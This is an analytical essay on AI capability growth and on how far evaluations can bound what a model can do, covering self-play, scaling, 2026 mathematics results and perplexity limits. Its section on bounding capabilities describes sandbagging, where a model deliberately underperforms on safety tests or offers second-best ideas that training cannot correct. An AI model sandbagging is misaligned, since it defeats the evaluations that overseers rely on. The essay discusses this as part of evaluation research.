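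Someone still has to supply the answers for Cog-DRIFT's easier questions. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) had a model write its own practice questions. One copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the proposer, wrote questions with answers. A second copy, the solver, trained on them for a few steps and then tried a sample of hard mathematics problems, each of which the model had failed 128 times in a row.

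The proposer never saw those problems, and it earned a reward only if the solver had improved on them. Self-play usually rewards the proposer instead for questions that the solver gets right about half the time.

Training on the proposer's best questions together with the hard problems worked better than training on the hard problems alone. On competition questions from the MATH dataset, it raised the share of problems solved within 32 attempts by 9.3 percentage points, roughly doubling it. On a second set, the gain was 4.2 points. Spending more computation directly on the hard problems did not produce the same improvement.

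Only 33% of the best questions had correct answers, though 63% made mathematical sense. Proposers that earned the usual self-play reward wrote correct answers 55% of the time, but their solvers did worse, probably because the questions had become too similar. A solver can apparently practise a useful method on a sensible question even when its answer is wrong.

When retested, the untrained model solved about 8% of the problems within 32 attempts, so the starting point was not truly zero. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a problem with an 8% chance of being solved in 32 attempts has a $0.92^4$, or 72%, chance of remaining unsolved after 128.

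Sundaram and colleagues suggest that the method draws out knowledge the model already has but that ordinary sampling and training can't reach. If so, a test that only samples answers will miss some latent ability. One result partly supports this. The trained proposer was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems, so writing useful practice questions seems to be a separate skill from solving difficult ones, and the model was better at writing them.

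The reward still depended on real problems with known answers. In *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, a talk on the same work, Sundaram describes areas where nobody can check the answers as an open question. To apply this to research judgement, a developer would need at least a small set of hard decisions whose results are known. The proposer could then write practice material based on them.

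### Do less constrained tasks take off later?

In an online discussion of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, one participant suggested that self-play might also work on open-ended tasks, but later than on mathematics and code. Fiction writing would need more computation before it improved at all. The participant illustrated this idea with Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The rules are the same on any size of board, so Jones could vary the difficulty by changing the size, from 3×3 to 9×9. With each extra row and column, playing any better than random took four times as much computation, and playing perfectly took seven times as much.

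Going from 3×3 to 9×9 takes six such steps, so the larger board needs about $4^6$, or 4,096, times as much training before play visibly improves. If a developer's computing budget grew fourfold a year, play on each board size would start to improve a year after the one before. Someone who looked only at the largest board would see six years of random play and then rapid improvement.

A developer could anticipate some of this by using more computation on each move. On the 9×9 board, Jones found that about 15 times as much search during play could make up for having only a tenth of the training.

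Hex is less comparable to open-ended tasks than the curves make it seem. Every game of Hex has a winner, so even two random players produce a win to reinforce and a loss to avoid. Performance rose later on larger boards because they were harder, not because they lacked this signal. Writing fiction has no such built-in signal, so without a good judge, performance might not improve however much computation a developer used.

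Other participants raised this objection at the time, asking where the feedback would come from outside mathematics, code and games. One answer was to invent checks, such as scoring a summary by how well someone could reconstruct the book from it. Another participant pointed out that checking a prediction in laboratory biology may take months, so making hundreds of predictions a day would be of little use.

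### Why the gains would be uneven

These experiments suggest that open-ended tasks won't all improve at the same time. Tasks that a developer can divide into checkable parts should improve before tasks with one final judgement, and research that can be scored within minutes should improve before research whose value takes years to judge. If a task can't be checked at all, improvement may have to carry over from related tasks, as some of SCOPE's and G-Zero's small gains did.

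A judge that improves steadily could also produce a sudden gain. If a judge passes good proposals at rate $a$ and bad ones at rate $b$, the odds that a passed proposal is good are $a/b$ times the odds before judging, as with the filter in self-verified distillation. Suppose 1% of a model's proposals are good at first, and after each round of training it writes good proposals as often as they appeared among those that passed.

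| Judge passes good proposals | Judge passes bad proposals | Rounds to go from 1% good to about 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Never |
| 50% | 45% | 63 |
| 60% | 40% | 16 |
| 90% | 10% | 3 |

A developer who can run only five rounds would gain very little from the judges in the first three rows, but would get most of the possible gain from the judge in the last row. In practice, the model also learns to write bad proposals that the judge likes, which raises $b$ from round to round. A slightly useful judge could therefore stop being useful long before round 63.

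### Mathematics in 2026

The clearest recent example of a sudden change is in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 were resolved in six months of 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

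Some of this suddenness comes from counting only open problems, which are open because people have failed to solve them. A model that improves steadily from school exercises to expert level will solve almost none of them until it nears that level, and may then solve many within months. djbinder points out that people mocked leading models a few years ago for failing to multiply numbers consistently, and that in mid-2025 the news was that they had matched the best high-school students. The change would look less abrupt on a scale that included easier problems.

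But partial results didn't always give much warning. The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that certain zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. OpenAI's October result ruled out zeros in the outer eighth of the strip on each side. The mathematician Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, called this a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the hypothesis. An Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the full hypothesis on 20 November, about six weeks later.

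We can't tell from the count whether the change came from better models or better elicitation. OpenAI and Anthropic used new, unreleased models for their best-known results, and OpenAI also ran 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. The unit distance result has been reproduced with a public model, which suggests that elicitation accounts for some of the change, but nobody has measured how much.

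The companies also tried far more problems than before. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each October result cost $100 to $1,000 in computation. At that price, trying all 4,000 problems would cost $400,000 to $4 million. The choice of problems matters too, since an earlier OpenAI announcement reported success on 45% of a different set, compared with about 9% in October.

Models' mathematical ability was uneven before the autumn. In an interview with Epoch AI, Daniel Litt said that research takes many different skills and that models had not really solved problems requiring creativity. In August, Quanta Magazine wrote that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come on Erdős's problems. Two months later, only 21% of OpenAI's results were counterexamples, and the results covered most broad areas of mathematics, so whatever had held models back in the other areas was temporary.

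Progress in mathematics is a poor guide to when models might suddenly improve at open-ended tasks, because mathematical answers could be checked automatically all along. If models suddenly improved at mathematics because they had become good enough to learn from those checks, the same could happen on open-ended tasks only after someone found a usable way to check them.

### The case for gradual gains

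In Jones's experiments, once a program began to beat random play, its rating rose smoothly with computation, without the jump Jones had thought might come when a program discovered a key idea about the game. Results on small boards also predicted results on larger ones. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) reports similar regularity in two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. It also notes that researchers had sometimes missed such regularities because of the units they used for playing strength.

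Average performance on a collection of tasks can improve gradually even if performance on each task jumps suddenly. Research involves thousands of different judgements, and a model will probably become good at them at different times. If 1,000 abilities each appear suddenly, but at different times over ten years, the total will grow by about two a week on average. The total would jump only if many of the abilities depended on the same missing piece, such as a judge that works across many fields.

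Existing graded measures of research judgement also show little sign of a hidden build-up. Picking the better of two proposals doesn't require a model to reach a threshold, so steady improvement should steadily raise its accuracy. Baig and colleagues found no consistent rise across model generations. But their 92 pairs give a standard error of about five percentage points, so an improvement from 52% to 58% could easily go unnoticed. Jaffe and Sherburn measured foresight about experiments on a much larger sample and also found only slow improvement.

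Progress that is gradual inside a company can look sudden to everyone else. One suggestion in the discussion of o1 and o3 was that a developer might keep its strongest models private, use their answers to train the next ones, and release only occasional smaller versions. Outsiders would then miss the intermediate models, just as Go players never played against the half-trained versions of AlphaZero. In October 2026 the public saw hundreds of proofs from a model it couldn't use, but not whatever weaker versions OpenAI had tested before it.

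## Can anyone set an upper limit on what a model could do?

Many safety rules depend on showing that a model can't do something, such as help someone develop a new biological weapon. Developers usually support the claim with a test that the model fails, but a failed test only shows what the model did with the testers' methods. Suppose $S$ is the score they measured, $g$ is the most that better elicitation could add, and $T$ is the score at which the model becomes dangerous. The model is below the danger level only if

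$$S + g < T.$$

If the model's score $S$ is 40 and the danger level is 60, the conclusion that the model is below the danger level holds when better elicitation could add at most 10 points and fails when it could add 25. Testers can measure $S$, but they have to argue for a value of $g$, the most that better elicitation could add.

Redwood Research divides that argument in two. The first part concerns whether other people could get more out of the model than the testers did, which is mostly a comparison of labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and each is likely to be more skilled. But no team can match all the machine-learning researchers who might later publish a better method. The second part concerns whether the model itself might do better in real use than it did in the test, and it rests on different assumptions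 for prompting and for fine-tuning.

### What prompting has to assume

Testers usually prompt a "helpful-only" version of the model, which developers have trained to follow all requests, including harmful ones. To treat its score as a limit, they need three assumptions:

1. They have listed the plausible ways in which the model might underperform. Examples are sandbagging (doing badly on purpose to appear safe), reluctance to do harm, and imitating what a person would do.
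2. Helpful-only training has removed most of these behaviours. This is plausible for a behaviour that also appears during that training. A model that is reluctant to do harm will refuse some training requests, and the trainers can correct it.
3. Any behaviour that remains is unlikely. A model might sandbag on only a few important tests and so escape correction. Testers can check whether it is able to think of that strategy, whether its scores fit the trend from earlier models, and whether it fails easy problems while solving hard ones.

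When the task is to choose a research direction and nobody has trusted examples or scores, the list of behaviours is hard to complete because testers don't know what a full effort would look like. The second assumption fails more clearly, because trainers can't recognise a model's second-best idea the way they can recognise a refusal. A model could therefore offer second-best ideas throughout training without anyone correcting it.

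The checks for sandbagging don't help much either. Scores on TASTE show no consistent trend across models, so a model that held back would not stand out. Redwood's author did not think the models of the time could do targeted sandbagging, but those models were much weaker than today's.

### What fine-tuning has to assume

Fine-tuning on the task can remove underperformance that prompting leaves in place, but only if the training examples include the behaviour. Redwood gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing. If a model underperforms on just one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half and is never used in training. For an open-ended task, a developer could come close to including the behaviour in training by drawing research questions at random for both halves, although a small sample might miss rare but important cases.

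Training must also penalise underperformance, which requires demonstrations as good as anything the model could do in real use and graders that can recognise its best work. People can compensate for lower ability by working longer, such as by spending a week demonstrating something the model does in five minutes. Extra time helps little when the right choice depends on experiments that nobody has run. Copying people may also be the wrong strategy, as on RE-Bench. Without trusted demonstrations or scores, the assumption that training penalises underperformance fails, and more training of the same kind can't fix that.

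Even a good training signal has to work with the examples that developers can afford. Redwood expects a simple habit such as sandbagging to need few examples, and the experiments with password-locked models support this. But there are several ways it could go wrong:

- **Rare failures.** If a model underperforms on 1% of the training tasks, correcting this hardly changes its average loss, so training may leave the habit in place.
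- **Unexplored strategies.** In RL, a model could avoid a promising approach, so that training never gets a success to reinforce. A supervisor can tell it to try that approach, but on an open-ended task the supervisor may not know which approach is promising.
- **Long tasks.** A model might learn over a month of work by extending skills it practised over days. Developers may be unable to train for the longer period directly, and the same could be true of research that takes months to judge.

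For open-ended work, then, efficient training is uncertain, but the missing training signal is enough to defeat the argument.

### How a developer describes its limits

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic ran its main risk tests on Mythos, whose safeguards in biology and cybersecurity are more permissive, so blocked requests should have hidden less of the model's ability.

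Anthropic judged that Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged that the model fell short of the next threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic held this second judgement "with some uncertainty" and gave the model the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

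Anthropic considered the model well below its own staff at AI research, and considered its effect on the pace of the company's research to be in line with current trends. METR's outside testing was consistent with this. Outside tests help only if the testers have enough access. In 2024, a critic of how an earlier Claude model was tested warned that evaluators with shallow access could miss dangerous abilities that users with more time and better methods later find.

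Both judgements partly concern open-ended work, because much of an expert's value is in knowing what to try. Keeping the safeguards is sensible while $g$ is uncertain, but it doesn't measure $g$. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about biology for Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden large improvement in advance.

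Redwood proposes repeating the tests as scaffolds and training techniques improve. This can work while a company keeps the weights secure, because the company can add safeguards or withdraw the model if a new method raises the score. It can't do either once the weights are public, so before releasing them it has to forecast how much future elicitation methods could raise the score.

### Measuring what a model has absorbed

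Testers could avoid some of these problems by measuring what a model has learned instead of how well it performs. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026). He argues that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. The natural measure is how well the model predicts text it has never seen.

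If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th actual token of a text with $N$ tokens, then

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = 2^L.$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their surprise is 1, 2 and 3 bits, an average of 2 bits, so the perplexity is $2^2 = 4$. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Developers often report the log-perplexity, $L$, also called the pretraining loss.

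The test needs no demonstrations, graders or clever prompts. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards before each step.

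*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI puts GPT-3.5's log-perplexity at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, but the scale can't show which ones. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

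### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own curve, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

Most importantly, loss does not measure anything that happens in RL. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

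| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit set between these two levels of loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also scored 130, 133 and 140 despite having nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

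The nearly identical losses also make it less likely that o1's large gains in mathematics came from a better base model. They don't show whether RL revealed an ability the base model already had or taught it a new one, but in either case the loss didn't predict the gain.

Kaplan's next objection is that a company could easily game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter "z". The model could be extremely capable, but if it gives "z" a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing that letter is infinite. Auditors would spot this trick, but subtler ones might require them to train the model further to bring out abilities the company had disguised. The measure would then depend on elicitation, which it was meant to avoid.

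Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more RL. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, he thinks RL carries a greater risk of making models behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

He would track loss alongside a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions would catch a model like o3. But all three measure what a model displays, so each depends on the assumptions about elicitation that perplexity was supposed to make unnecessary.

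Pachocki had himself listed advances outside pretraining as a challenge, along with the difficulty of comparing companies. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as one part of a larger set of limits. They warn that companies would keep finding better training methods while the limit held. If someone then lifted or broke it, those unused methods could produce very rapid growth. This overhang would consist of techniques rather than abilities already in a model.

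### Can trends replace a proven limit?

One claim is that four years of elicitation might let today's models automate 95% of AI research tasks. A critic replied that this was vague and might already be true on some readings. The critic thought that if it meant nearly complete automation, people could get a pretty good sense of whether it was true by extrapolating trends, though not easily.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, provides a trend that bears on this. He took 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted an equation of the form

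$$\text{score} = a - bL + 6.9\,t,$$

where $L$ is the base model's log-perplexity, $t$ is the release date in years, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. At the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace did not depend on better text prediction. If the same holds for closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the rate of progress.

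Four more years at 6.9 points a year would add about 28 points, or roughly two years of progress at the pace of the best open models. This is a usable estimate of $g$ but not an upper limit. It extends 18 months of data to four years and compares different base models instead of tracking continued work on one. Some of the yearly gain may also be new ability that post-training added.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that when larger pretraining runs drove most progress, regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources that went into it. New methods make such predictions less reliable. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Extending the old trend for two years would have predicted only about half of the progress that followed.

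In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that pretraining progress has also sped up, with OpenAI's log-perplexity falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured it on a small set of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports Toby Ord's concern that the acceleration might be an artefact of the measurement.

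People who rely on trends can answer that these were changes of slope, not leaps, and that frequent updates keep the errors small. A forecaster who updated Epoch's trend line six months after the 2024 change would have been wrong by about five months' progress at the old pace. Claude Mythos Preview, a striking exception in 2026, scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, which is also about five months' progress. A developer could allow for an error of that size in its rules. Frequent updates are much less useful for a model with public weights, because nobody can recall it if progress turns out to be faster than the trend predicted.

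A margin in index points also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of danger. For some tasks, such as designing a new weapon, a single success may be enough to be dangerous, and a small rise in the index could mean going from never succeeding to succeeding once.

Extrapolation is weakest for research judgement, where even the choice of unit is uncertain. TasteVal's compute multiplier has recently doubled about every three months, while final scores on the same tasks have doubled every 14.6 months. Extended for a year, the first trend gives a 16-fold improvement and the second about a 1.8-fold improvement. A regulator who wanted to set a limit on research ability would have to choose which trend to use.
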